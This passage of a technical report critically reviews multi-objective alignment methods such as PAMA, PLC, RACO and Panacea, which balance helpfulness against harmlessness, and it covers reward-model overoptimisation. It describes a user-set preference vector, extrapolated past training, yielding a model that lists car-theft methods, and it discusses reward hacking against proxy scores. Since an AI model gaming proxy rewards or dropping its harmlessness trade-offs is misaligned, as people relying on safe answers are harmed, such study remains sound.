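| PAMA | 2.3159 | 1.4179 | 0.4406 | 3.1400 |

On GPT-2, PAMA dominates both of the other methods. It came close to the maximum length reward of 1.5 while also producing the most positive reviews. This is He and Maghsudi's best-supported result because they ran the experiment with eight random seeds, although neither reward concerns safety.

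On LLaMA-2, none of the three models dominates another, so all three are on the empirical front. PAMA's model is the most harmless but has the lowest length reward, while MGDA-UB's has the highest length reward but is the least harmless. The length reward is the answer's length in characters divided by 140, so answers averaged roughly 440 characters for PAMA, 750 for the weighted sum and 1,270 for MGDA-UB. He and Maghsudi nevertheless write that PAMA "effectively optimizes both harmlessness and length" and that the other methods struggle to balance the two.

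Their description of the training curves for this experiment also fits poorly with the test scores. They say PAMA was strong on length and the weighted sum failed to make lasting progress, but on the test prompts the weighted sum's length reward was 70% higher than PAMA's.

A developer who cared mostly about harmlessness would still prefer PAMA's model, since longer answers are not necessarily better. But He and Maghsudi give results for only one weighted sum, and a sum that gave harmlessness more weight might have matched PAMA. They also used a single seed for LLaMA-2, so chance may explain some of the difference. A third experiment, which trained the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL for humour and length, also used one seed. PAMA and the weighted sum both produced long answers, but only PAMA greatly improved humour.

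The comparison with MGDA-UB suggests that removing negative advantages matters a lot in practice. On GPT-2 XL, MGDA-UB's humour reward fell during training. The paper doesn't include a baseline that uses a weighted sum of clipped advantages, which would have shown whether PAMA's gains come from the clipping alone. Its experiments therefore give little evidence that Pareto stationarity explains PAMA's success.

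### Letting the majority overrule an objection

*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods like PAMA are too cautious. If every update must avoid harming any objective, training may stop at a poor compromise, even when it could reach a model that is better on every objective by temporarily letting one get worse. The paper makes the same criticism of weighted sums, where training stops wherever the weighted gradients cancel. The three-answer example supports part of this argument, since PAMA stays at a model that another model dominates.

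Their alternative, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), starts from a weighted sum but reduces an objection when the other rewards favour the answer. For reward k, the method first adds up the other advantages:

Sₖ = Σ wⱼAⱼ / ‖w₋ₖ‖, over all j other than k,

where w₋ₖ is the list of the other rewards' weights. With two rewards, Sₖ is simply the other reward's advantage. If Aₖ is negative and Sₖ is not, PLC multiplies Aₖ by

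mₖ = 2 / (1 + exp(Sₖ/τ)).

Otherwise, mₖ is 1. The temperature τ controls how sharply the multiplier falls as support from the other rewards grows. PPO then trains on Σ wₖmₖAₖ.

With equal weights and τ = 0.5, an answer with advantages of 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness gets a combined advantage of about 1.5, so the negative harmlessness advantage has almost no effect. With advantages of 1 and −3, the combined value is about 0.14, so PLC slightly reinforces an answer that an ordinary weighted sum would make less likely. If the helpfulness advantage is 3, PLC would make the answer less likely only if the harmlessness advantage were below about −607.

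With two rewards, PAMA therefore reinforces an answer only if both reward models score it well, while PLC often reinforces an answer that only one of them scores well. PLC does make answers that both score badly less likely, so it would escape the three-answer trap. But it tolerates losses equally on every objective, and a developer might accept a temporary loss of humour but not of harmlessness.

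### Does leniency lead to better compromises?

Tan and colleagues use the latent surplus to distinguish bad stationary points from good ones. An objective's latent surplus is the fastest rate at which the weighted total of the other objectives can rise in a direction that worsens that objective. They call a stationary point with a large surplus a "risk-averse equilibrium" and one with a negligible surplus a "Pareto consensus equilibrium".

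This test doesn't separate bad compromises from good ones. Where the weighted gradients cancel, the surplus for objective k equals its weight times the length of its gradient. The surplus is therefore negligible for every objective only if every weighted gradient is close to zero, so hardly any conflict is left. In the MUNBa counterexample, the two losses have minima at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The point (0, 0) is Pareto optimal, and no other point has a lower equal-weight average loss. But both gradients have length 1 there, so the surplus is 0.5 and the point counts as a trap under the definition.

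The theorems have the same weakness. Theorem 1 shows that PLC still moves at a point where the weighted gradients cancel. To show that moving helps, Tan and colleagues assume that the weighted total of the rewards doesn't curve downwards in the direction the majority prefers, though the proof needs it to curve upwards. At (0, 0) in the example, the total curves downwards in every direction, so any move lowers it. The assumption therefore excludes the good compromises a user would want training to keep.

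According to Theorem 2, PLC converges to a consensus equilibrium. The proof assumes that the advantages shrink to zero near the optimum, so that the leniency disappears. Advantages also vanish when a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, whether good or bad. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the leniency might last a long time in practice and suggest reducing it on a fixed schedule.

The experiments support PLC better than the theory does. Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. They scored the answers with the two reward models and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rate them from 0 to 10. They compared PLC with Rewarded Soups, which averages the parameters of separately trained models; RiC, which puts the desired rewards in the prompt; and GAPO, which is based on MGDA.

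| Method | Helpfulness (judge) | Harmlessness (judge) | Helpfulness (reward model) | Harmlessness (reward model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 4.03 | 8.33 | −0.68 | −0.09 |
| RiC | 4.41 | 8.56 | 1.42 | −0.10 |
| GAPO | 5.18 | 8.87 | 1.72 | −0.33 |
| PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 | 1.93 | 0.18 |

PLC dominates the other three methods on both kinds of score, though models trained on a single reward beat it on particular measures, with one reaching 1.12 on the harmlessness reward model. When Tan and colleagues varied the weights, PLC's models also formed a better empirical front than the other methods' models did. In a separate test, removing the leniency, which turns PLC into a weighted sum, lowered the rewards.

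GAPO's lower scores don't prove that it was stuck at a stationary point, since Tan and colleagues don't report the size of its gradients when training ended. They also trained GAPO at a quarter of PLC's learning rate, though for twice as many passes through the data. They did not test PAMA.

The spreads in the paper are across test prompts, not training runs, so it is also unclear how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. In a test on humour and helpfulness, the sum of the two rewards was 2.68 at τ = 0.01, fell to 1.66 at τ = 0.5, rose to 2.38 at τ = 1 and fell again to 1.77 at τ = 5. The lowest total came from τ = 0.5, the setting Tan and colleagues list for their experiments. This uneven pattern may mean that chance differences between runs are large.

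One of their sample answers shows behaviour that leniency could encourage. A user asks whether to skip paying a ticket. Before this training, the model advises against it. The PLC model says yes and calls ticket costs "a common form of unfair or unnecessary taxation", then recommends paying all fees required by law. A single answer can't show how common such advice is, or that leniency caused it. But if the helpfulness model gave an answer like this a high score, PLC could reinforce it despite a low score from the harmlessness model, whereas PAMA would neither reinforce nor discourage it.

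## Preference training for helpfulness and harmlessness (RACO)

PAMA and PLC need reward models to score the answers that a language model writes during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the model directly on a fixed set of comparisons, so it needs no reward models or new answers. Each comparison has a prompt, an answer y⁺ that people preferred and an answer y⁻ that they rejected.

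DPO starts from a reference model, usually one that developers have already trained to follow instructions. For each comparison, it computes how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer:

z = β[log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))].

Here π(y) is the probability the model being trained gives to answer y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and β is a constant. The loss is −log σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so it falls as z rises. Before training, z is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, then with β = 0.1, z rises to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63.

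People may find one answer more helpful and the other more harmless. Developers can train on both judgments by computing a separate DPO loss for each objective and adding the two with fixed weights. Suppose helpfulness has weight w, harmlessness has weight 1 − w, and z measures the model's shift towards the more helpful answer. When the labels disagree on a pair, the weighted loss for that pair is lowest where σ(z) = w. With w = 0.8, the best z is log 4, or about 1.39. With equal weights, the best z is 0, which means no shift from the starting model. When the labels agree, raising z lowers both losses.

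### How RACO corrects the weighted sum

A step along the weighted gradient may improve the objective with more weight and worsen the other. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (RACO), by Chen and colleagues, tries to reduce this damage with a version of CAGrad, which looks near the average gradient for a direction that helps the worst-served objective. RACO searches around the user's weighted gradient instead of the average, and it limits the correction. Each update has five steps:

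1. Draw a small batch of comparisons and compute the gradient gᵢ of each objective's DPO loss.
2. Combine the gradients with the user's weights wᵢ to get g₀ = Σ wᵢgᵢ.
3. Find correction weights pᵢ, non-negative and summing to one, whose mixture G = Σ pᵢgᵢ minimises G·g₀ + c‖g₀‖‖G‖. This favours the objectives that g₀ serves badly.
4. Clip each pᵢ so that it is no larger than wᵢ, and call the new mixture G̃.
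5. Move the parameters by −η(g₀ + c‖g₀‖G̃/‖G̃‖), where η is the step size.

The correction radius c lies between 0 and 1 and sets the length of the correction relative to g₀. At c = 0, RACO is ordinary training on the weighted sum.

The conflicting gradients from the earlier examples show the effect. Suppose the helpfulness gradient is (5, 0), the harmlessness gradient is (−2, 1), and the user gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8.

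| Method | Direction | Rate at which helpfulness loss falls | Rate at which harmlessness loss rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (c = 0) | (3.60, 0.20) | 18.0 | 7.0 |
| RACO, c = 0.4 | (2.31, 0.84) | 11.6 | 3.8 |
| RACO, c = 0.8 | (1.02, 1.49) | 5.1 | 0.6 |

RACO slows the damage to harmlessness but doesn't stop it, even though MGDA could improve both losses from the same point. According to the abstract, weighted losses "may fail to identify update directions that simultaneously improve all objectives". This criticism is correct, but it also applies to RACO.

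Clipping makes no difference in this example. Step 3 puts all the correction weight on harmlessness, and step 4 cuts that weight from 1 to 0.2. Step 5 then rescales the mixture to its full length, which undoes the cut. When one objective has all the correction weight, clipping can't keep the correction from giving that objective more than its assigned importance, which is the purpose Chen and colleagues describe. Clipping changes the direction only when both correction weights are positive.

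### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 3.1 concerns the weighted loss L_w = Σ wᵢLᵢ. If the gradients change at a bounded rate and the step size is small enough, then over the first T steps

smallest ‖∇L_w‖² ≤ 2L_w(start) / (η(1 − c²)T).

Any point that training converges to is therefore a stationary point of the weighted loss, and so Pareto stationary by the weighted-sum argument. This guarantee is more useful than MGDA's because the user's weights help determine where training can stop.

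Ordinary weighted-sum training has the same guarantee, which is the theorem with c = 0. Its bound is also smaller, because the factor 1/(1 − c²) is 1 at c = 0, 1.19 at c = 0.4 and 2.78 at c = 0.8, the largest c in the experiments. A larger upper bound doesn't prove that training is slower, but the theorem can't explain why RACO would do better than the weighted sum.

The proof uses only the fact that RACO's correction is no longer than c‖g₀‖, not how RACO chooses it, so the theorem would still hold if the algorithm picked the correction at random or always pointed it towards more harmful answers. If RACO does find better models, it must be because it reaches better stationary points of the same weighted loss or is at a better place when training stops.

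Theorem 3.2 compares clipped corrections with unclipped ones. With two objectives, clipping never turns the correction further from g₀ and often turns it closer, so the guaranteed decrease in the weighted loss from a single step is at least as large as without clipping. Chen and colleagues call this acceleration, but the theorem doesn't compare RACO with the plain weighted sum. It also doesn't cover a whole run, in which the clipped and unclipped versions would visit different points.

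Their own toy example makes the difference clear. It has two prompts on which the objectives disagree completely, with weights of 0.05 and 0.95.

| Method | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum, 1 step | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Unclipped CAGrad, 1 step | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Clipped CAGrad, 1 step | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Weighted sum, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
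| Unclipped CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Clipped CAGrad, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

After one step, the clipped version has the lowest weighted loss, largely because its correction points in almost the same direction as g₀ and so makes the step longer. But it also raises the first loss more than the weighted-sum step does, while unclipped CAGrad lowers both losses. Clipping therefore loses the joint improvement that the correction was meant to achieve.

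After 100 steps, the weighted sum has the lowest weighted loss of the three methods. The minimum possible in this problem is 0.20. The weighted loss has only one stationary point here, so by Theorem 3.1 all three methods would eventually reach the same model.

Chen and colleagues say in the appendix that Theorem 3.1 doesn't imply global Pareto optimality, doesn't cover training on small random batches, and gives no guarantee about data outside the training set.

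### How RACO performed

The safety experiments used BeaverTails, a dataset of paired answers to safety-relevant prompts with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Chen and colleagues trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, four models with about 4 billion parameters each. They weighted helpfulness at 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, and gave harmlessness the remainder.

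One baseline was the plain weighted sum of DPO losses. The other was AMoPO, which also needs no reward model. According to *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026), AMoPO balances the objectives based on the model's confidence in what it generates.

Two existing scoring models rated the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1 also chose between RACO's answers and each baseline's, under instructions that put harmlessness first. The table gives RACO's win rates against the two baselines for three of the trained models.

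| Model | Helpfulness weight 0.2 | Helpfulness weight 0.5 | Helpfulness weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.86%, 78.92% | 50.60%, 59.03% | 53.01%, 66.27% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 57.83%, 43.37% | 64.46%, 49.39% | 53.61%, 54.21% |
| Gemma3-4B-Instruct | 47.59%, 45.78% | 48.80%, 47.00% | 54.82%, 63.86% |

On the fourth model, Gemma3-4B-Base, RACO won 59.04% and 71.08% of judgements at equal weights, and 70.48% and 76.51% when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8. The results are good overall, but RACO lost more often than it won in six of the table's 18 comparisons. The percentages are all consistent with 166 judgements per comparison, so a result within about eight points of 50% could be due to chance.

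Chen and colleagues call the lower win rates "more moderate" and attribute them to RACO's trade-off. When harmlessness has a high weight, RACO's models are slightly less harmless than the baselines' models but much more helpful. Neither model dominates the other, though the trade may well be a good one. A developer who gave harmlessness a weight of 0.8 presumably wanted a harmless model, and the baselines did slightly better by that standard.

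According to the paper, only RACO consistently improved the balance between the two objectives on Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemma3-4B-Instruct, the two models on which it lost some of the judged comparisons. A method can therefore appear to offer better trade-offs while producing answers that a safety-focused judge ranks lower.

The same weight can also produce different compromises in different methods. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) cites an older result that evenly spaced weights in a weighted sum can give very unevenly spaced points on the Pareto front. With five weights, the baseline's curve may have a large gap where RACO's models lie. At a weight of 0.7, for example, the baseline might have produced a model as good as RACO's at 0.8.

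Tuning is another difference. Chen and colleagues tried several values of c and settled on 0.4 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 0.7 for Gemma3-4B-Instruct and 0.8 for both base models. They report no similar search for the baselines, such as over learning rates.

RACO also had the best trade-offs in a summarisation test, where the objectives were quality and brevity. In 60% of the 92,858 training examples, the summary that won on quality lost on brevity. On such pairs the two validation scores add up to one, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. A method can improve both scores only through pairs on which the objectives agree. RACO's advantage in this test may come from learning those pairs better, but the paper doesn't show whether longer training on the weighted sum would do the same.

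### Do specialised optimisers beat weighted sums?

Researchers in other areas of machine learning had argued for years about whether specialised multi-objective optimisers help. Two studies from 2022 concluded that they gave no real advantage.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared the simplest baseline, an equally weighted sum of the task losses, with MGDA, PCGrad and several other methods on three image benchmarks and on simulated robot tasks. Every method had the usual protections against overfitting, which is when a model fits its training data too closely to do well on new data. None of the other methods consistently beat the sum.

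Training with the plain sum was also much faster. On a 40-task face dataset, PCGrad took about 35 times as long per pass through the data. On 50 robot tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that specialised methods looked better in earlier papers because they reduce overfitting. MGDA, and PCGrad with two tasks, can stop at Pareto stationary points where training on the plain sum of the losses would continue. In the experiments, MGDA did stop further from the stationary points of the summed loss. Stopping early can help on new data, but techniques that need less compute have the same effect.

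The study closest to language models is *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* by Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022). They trained Transformers to translate from English into French and one other language. For the weighted sum, they varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90% and plotted the resulting front. They also tuned the learning rate for every method.

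With Chinese or German as the second language, MGDA, PCGrad and three other methods all produced results on the same front as the weighted sums. In most runs, the weights that these methods adjust during training barely changed. With Romanian, which had 610,320 training examples compared with 40.9 million for French, a weighting of about 0.3 to 0.7 gave the best test results on both languages. The specialised methods stayed near equal weights and did significantly worse.

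Xin and colleagues also simulated tuning with only three learning rates and found that the choice of those three caused six to seven times as much variation as the random seed. Repeating a run with new seeds can therefore make an under-tuned baseline look reliably worse. They also found that computing separate gradients cut training speed from about 12 steps a second to 5. Using that time to train a network four times as deep on an ordinary weighted sum improved the whole front.

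### What weighted sums cannot reach

If every loss is convex, each point on the Pareto front can be reached by minimizing some weighted sum of the losses, so no other method can do better than a well-chosen weighted sum trained to convergence. Without convexity, weighted sums may miss some Pareto optimal points, as in the earlier example of dividing a total into three shares.

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that this can happen in a simple linear network with a shared layer and a separate output for each task. The tasks compete when the shared layer has fewer units than there are tasks. When the shared layer has one unit, weighted sums reach the whole front if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two tasks' predictions are negatively correlated. Otherwise, under some technical assumptions, weighted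 sums miss part of the front.

Suppose task A correlates positively with B, and B with C, but A correlates negatively with C. Flipping one task's sign changes two of the three correlations, so at least one is always negative. The points that weighted sums miss tend to be the balanced ones. Hu and colleagues tested 100,000 random weightings on three torques of a robot arm. The solutions clustered where the model did well on only one or two tasks, while MGDA found a balanced solution.

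This result is sound and shows a real advantage for MGDA, but it probably has little bearing on training for helpfulness and harmlessness. With two tasks and one shared unit, a single flip always removes a negative correlation, so weighted sums reach the whole front. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the front shrinks to a single point that is best for every task. Hu and colleagues say the same holds for nonlinear networks that are wide enough. They acknowledge that their theorems cover only two extreme widths of a linear network, with the same inputs for every task.

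DPO gives another reason to doubt that the limit applies. Each DPO loss is convex in the shifts z, but not in the network's parameters. If a model could set z separately for every training pair, every point on the front of the training losses would be reachable with some weighting. A model with 4 billion parameters is probably closer to that ideal than to a linear network with one shared unit, though training isn't guaranteed to find the best setting.

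Hu and colleagues show that choosing at random between two networks gives the average of their losses, which removes the dents in the front that weighted sums can't reach. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) similarly concludes that, in reinforcement learning, the solutions found with linear weights are sufficient when a system may act at random. Language models already choose their words at random, so a flexible enough model could imitate such a mixture. But the argument concerns average reward, and a model that gives a very harmful answer half the time and refuses the other half may have the same average as one that is always moderately cautious.

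### Equal weights and tuned weights

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, retested the question with 16 methods and harder problems. They measured the average percentage change relative to models trained on a single task each, where higher is better. They also tested fixed weights taken from the later stages of a specialised optimiser's run.

| Problem | Equal weights | Fixed weights | Best specialised optimiser |
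|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying one digit and redrawing another | −8.95 | −3.25 | −2.14 |
| Three street-scene tasks | −5.31 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Eleven properties of molecules | −135.7 | −53.66 | −53.62 |

Equal weights did much worse than the best optimiser on all three problems, which limits Kurin and colleagues' conclusion. Well-chosen fixed weights closed nearly all of that gap, as Xin and colleagues would have predicted. The specialised optimisers' own weights settled as training went on, which helps explain why fixed ones worked. On easier versions with similar tasks, the methods performed about equally.

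Before using fixed weights as a replacement, Gama and Grassi had to run an optimiser to find them. The weights were also unstable on the molecule data, where one set gave results from about −50 to −95. Searching for weights by trial and error is impractical with eleven tasks but much easier with two, where there is only one number to vary.

### Evidence from language models

Gama and Grassi did not test language tasks, and the newer evidence on language models is mixed. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) compared several well-tuned baselines and found results similar to those of the 2022 studies. However, it trained on different wordings of the same tasks, and the gradients generally pointed in similar directions, so there was less conflict than between helpfulness and harmlessness.

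Gradient conflict may also be a poor guide to whether a correction will help. *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding--Generation Trade-off?* (2026) studied models that both interpret and generate images. Across 252 sets of results, the size of the conflict correlated at only −0.19 with the quality of the trade-off, and removing the conflict at each step gave no statistically reliable improvement. In a DPO experiment on the same kind of model, *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) found the two gradients almost at right angles, so PCGrad has nothing to remove and is the same as ordinary averaging.

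Two studies favour specialised methods. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) uses gradients to adjust the reward weights during reinforcement learning and reports fronts that dominate those of fixed weights. The weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2, as the model learned to be brief early and then needed more training on accuracy. A fixed weight can't adjust in this way, although one set at 0.2 from the start might have performed nearly as well.

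The more direct evidence on safety comes from *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), which tried to stop models from refusing harmless requests. Halving the weight on the loss for harmful prompts made the model more willing to answer, but cut its safety scores on two tests from 0.96 to 0.86 and from 0.98 to 0.88. A method that removes selected directions from the gradients reduced needless refusals by a similar amount, with safety scores of 0.95 and 0.98. The study tried only two reduced weights, 0.75 and 0.5.

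## One model for every trade-off (Panacea)

RACO needs a separate training run for every set of weights, so a developer has to retrain the model to change the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) trains a single language model that takes the weights as an input, so the user can choose any balance without further training. According to the abstract, the paper proves that the method "recovers the entire Pareto front" under "mild conditions", which is a much stronger claim than reaching one Pareto optimal point.

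### Writing the preference into the parameters

The input is a preference vector λ, which has one non-negative weight per objective and a total of one. Panacea inserts it through low-rank adaptation, which leaves the network's original matrices of parameters fixed and adds a small trainable correction to each. With two objectives, each matrix becomes

W(λ) = W₀ + C + s(λ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + λ₂a₂b₂ᵀ).

W₀ is the original matrix. C is a correction that all preferences share, and it has rank eight, so it is a sum of eight products of a column and a row. Each objective adds one more such product, aᵢbᵢᵀ, and training sets a separate scale s for each matrix.

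At each step, Panacea draws a random preference vector, inserts it into every matrix and updates the trainable numbers to improve the objectives under that vector. It draws the extreme vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), more often than the others.

Zhong and colleagues combine the objectives in two ways. Let Jᵢ be the model's score on objective i, where higher is better. The weighted sum maximises λ₁J₁ + λ₂J₂. Tchebycheff aggregation maximises the smaller of λ₁(J₁ − z₁) and λ₂(J₂ − z₂), where zᵢ is an ideal score that no model exceeds. The differences are never positive, so this makes the largest weighted shortfall as small as possible. For example, with equal weights and an ideal score of 10:

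| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum | Largest weighted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 10 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| L | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.25 |
| M | 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Tchebycheff aggregation selects L, which no weighted sum would select. But a fourth model with scores of 5.5 and 7 would only tie with L, despite dominating it. In general, a Tchebycheff optimum is guaranteed only to be weakly Pareto optimal, but the proof in *Panacea* treats it as fully Pareto optimal. The method also requires the ideal scores. Zhong and colleagues find these hard to determine for reward models, so they consider Tchebycheff aggregation better suited to DPO, where the ideal score is zero.

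### Averaging separately trained models

Panacea's main competitor is a simpler method, *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023). It fine-tunes one copy of a model for each reward, all from the same starting point, then averages the copies' parameters in whatever proportions the user wants. This takes one training run per objective instead of one per preference.

Rame and colleagues state two "working hypotheses" rather than a general theorem: that the averaged model scores at least as well on each reward as the same average of the separate models' scores, and that the averaged models cover the Pareto front. They prove that both hold approximately when the rewards are quadratic functions with compatible curvature, an assumption they consider reasonable if fine-tuning changes the parameters only a little. They also say that the true front is unknown in real applications and has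 to be defined relative to a training procedure.

They compared the soups with models trained separately on weighted sums of the rewards. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so a lower score is better. On news summaries, the soups scored 0.367 and the separate models 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. The soups did about as well with much less computation. However, the reward models in the chatbot experiments all scored answers for adequacy, so those experiments didn't test the trade-off with harmlessness.

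Panacea is closer to this method than it looks. Because λ₁ + λ₂ = 1, the formula for each matrix can be rewritten as

W(λ) = λ₁W(1, 0) + λ₂W(0, 1).

Every Panacea model is therefore also an average of two extreme models, but Panacea trains the averages directly, while a rewarded soup trains only the extremes.

### The theorem and its two assumptions

Theorem 4.1 in *Panacea* makes two assumptions:

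1. For any preference vector λ, the model can bring the combined objective for λ to its maximum.
2. For a given λ, the models obtainable by varying the trained parameters include every possible probability distribution over responses.

Under these assumptions, a model that maximises the combined objective, averaged over random preference vectors, recovers the entire Pareto front "for almost every preference", meaning that any exceptions have a total probability of zero.

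The proof for weighted sums uses the second assumption to blend any two models into a third, so weighted sums can reach the whole front, as with Hu and colleagues' random mixtures. Under the first assumption, the model reaches the maximum for all preferences except a set with probability zero, because falling short on a set with positive probability would put its average below the maximum.

One step of the proof is wrong but can be fixed. It assumes that a blend of two models scores exactly the average of their scores, which fails because the objectives include logarithms of probabilities. With reinforcement learning or ordinary supervised training, the blend scores at least as well as the average, which is enough for the proof. With DPO, the blend can score worse than the average, but averaging the logarithms of the two models' probabilities gives a blend that works.

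A finite network does not easily meet the assumptions that Zhong and colleagues call "easy to satisfy". *Which Preferences to Train On?* points out that the proof needs a single set of trained parameters that is optimal for every preference at once. By the formula for W(λ), the best networks for all the trade-offs would have to lie on one straight line.

With DPO, raising z always lowers both losses when the labels agree, so a finite network can't satisfy the first assumption exactly. It can come close, but the theorem doesn't cover approximate solutions.

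The second assumption fails by a wide margin. Llama 2 has a 32,000-token vocabulary, which allows about a billion two-token answers to a single prompt. Specifying an arbitrary distribution over those answers takes about a billion independent numbers. Panacea trains roughly 25 million parameters on a 7-billion-parameter model, judging by Zhong and colleagues' figure for a slightly smaller adapter. They argue that a language model can represent any probability for a sequence, but the assumption requires it to match all the probabilities at once. *Which Preferences to Train On?* calls the convexity that follows from such blending "an idealization for any single parameterization".

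A useful trade-off may need only a small part of this flexibility, so Panacea may still work well even though the assumptions fail. But without them, the theorem can't show how close a trained model is to the front.

The theorem also assumes that training has reached the maximum of the averaged objective, but stochastic gradient training usually guarantees only a stationary point. The gradients for different preferences can cancel in the average, so the model for a particular preference may not even be Pareto stationary.

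An average can also hide poor results for a few preferences. If a model falls one point short on 5% of preferences, its average drops by only 0.05 points. Those preferences might be the ones that give harmlessness the most weight.

### Measuring distance to an unknown front

Zhong and colleagues tested Panacea on BeaverTails with versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2. They compared fronts mainly by hypervolume, the area of score combinations that lie above a fixed reference point and that at least one tested model matches or beats. They also averaged the inner product of each preference vector with the resulting scores, which measures how well a model's output fits the preference it is given. Higher is better for both measures. The table gives the results for the weighted-sum version of Panacea.

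| Starting model and training | Hypervolume: soups | Hypervolume: Panacea | Inner product: soups | Inner product: Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, reinforcement learning | 517.28 | 915.04 | 11.26 | 14.27 |
| Llama 2, reinforcement learning | 519.38 | 840.45 | 8.59 | 14.68 |
| Llama 1, DPO | 0.319 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.639 |
| Llama 2, DPO | 0.318 | 0.337 | 0.641 | 0.653 |

Panacea did much better with reinforcement learning and slightly better with DPO. The Tchebycheff version had a lower hypervolume (0.317) than the soups on Llama 1. The soups were also more evenly spread along the front for Llama 2 with reinforcement learning, although Zhong and colleagues write that Panacea consistently produces evenly distributed fronts. The soup baseline may have been weaker than it needed to be, because it averaged the factors of each low-rank correction separately before multiplying them, which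 isn't the same as averaging the finished matrices.

None of these numbers measures the distance to the true front. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can find the true front for a language model, so they use 11 separately trained models, one per preference, as an approximate upper bound. Panacea produced a better front than those models, which suggests that they fell short of the true front and can't show how much Panacea could still improve.

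A wider front also tends to have a higher hypervolume, even if parts of it should not be used. In the example from the start of the report, model A scored 95 on helpfulness and complied with 30% of harmful requests, while model B scored 85 and complied with 2%. If harmlessness is 100 minus the compliance rate and the reference point is zero on both scores, B alone has a hypervolume of 85 × 98 = 8,330. Adding A raises this to 9,030, even though A is far more harmful.

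### Who sets the preference vector

A complete front includes the model with all the preference weight on helpfulness. If Panacea's theorem held exactly, that model would be as helpful as possible, with no limit on how harmful it could be. A deployed model's safety therefore depends on who chooses the preference vector and which values they are allowed to choose.

In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user asks how a car can be stolen. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model refuses. At a harmlessness weight of 0.75, it already lists several methods, including hacking. At zero, it describes more techniques and adds advice on preventing theft. Zhong and colleagues started from models without safety training because released chat models were hard to steer towards helping with hazardous requests.

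They recommend limiting access to the "extremely helpful" model to certain users or occupations. Rame and colleagues similarly support "personalization within bounds". A company that runs the model on its own servers can enforce such a rule by setting a minimum weight for harmlessness. But a minimum weight doesn't limit harm directly, as the answer at 0.75 shows. Its effect also depends on how the rewards are scaled, since doubling every helpfulness score has the same effect as doubling the weight on helpfulness. Limiting measured harm instead has its own difficulties.

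If anyone can download the parameters, whoever runs the model chooses the preference vector, and they can go outside the range used in training. When Zhong and colleagues multiplied the preference vectors by eight in a test on humour, helpfulness and conciseness, Panacea still gave readable answers that followed the preferences.

### When higher scores mean worse answers

In Panacea's reinforcement learning experiments, the front consists of reward-model scores, and training hard against such a proxy can make the real outcome worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect with a single reward. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues used most of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million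 to 3 billion parameters.

They then trained language models to score well on the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from where they started. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). If α were three times β, the score would peak at about d = 7.4 and return to its starting level at about d = 20.

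Larger proxies and more preference data made the problem less severe. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and developed a law that includes the amount of preference data.

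DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO-style methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Retraining the reward model between rounds of reinforcement learning helps, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that the gains began to level off after three rounds.

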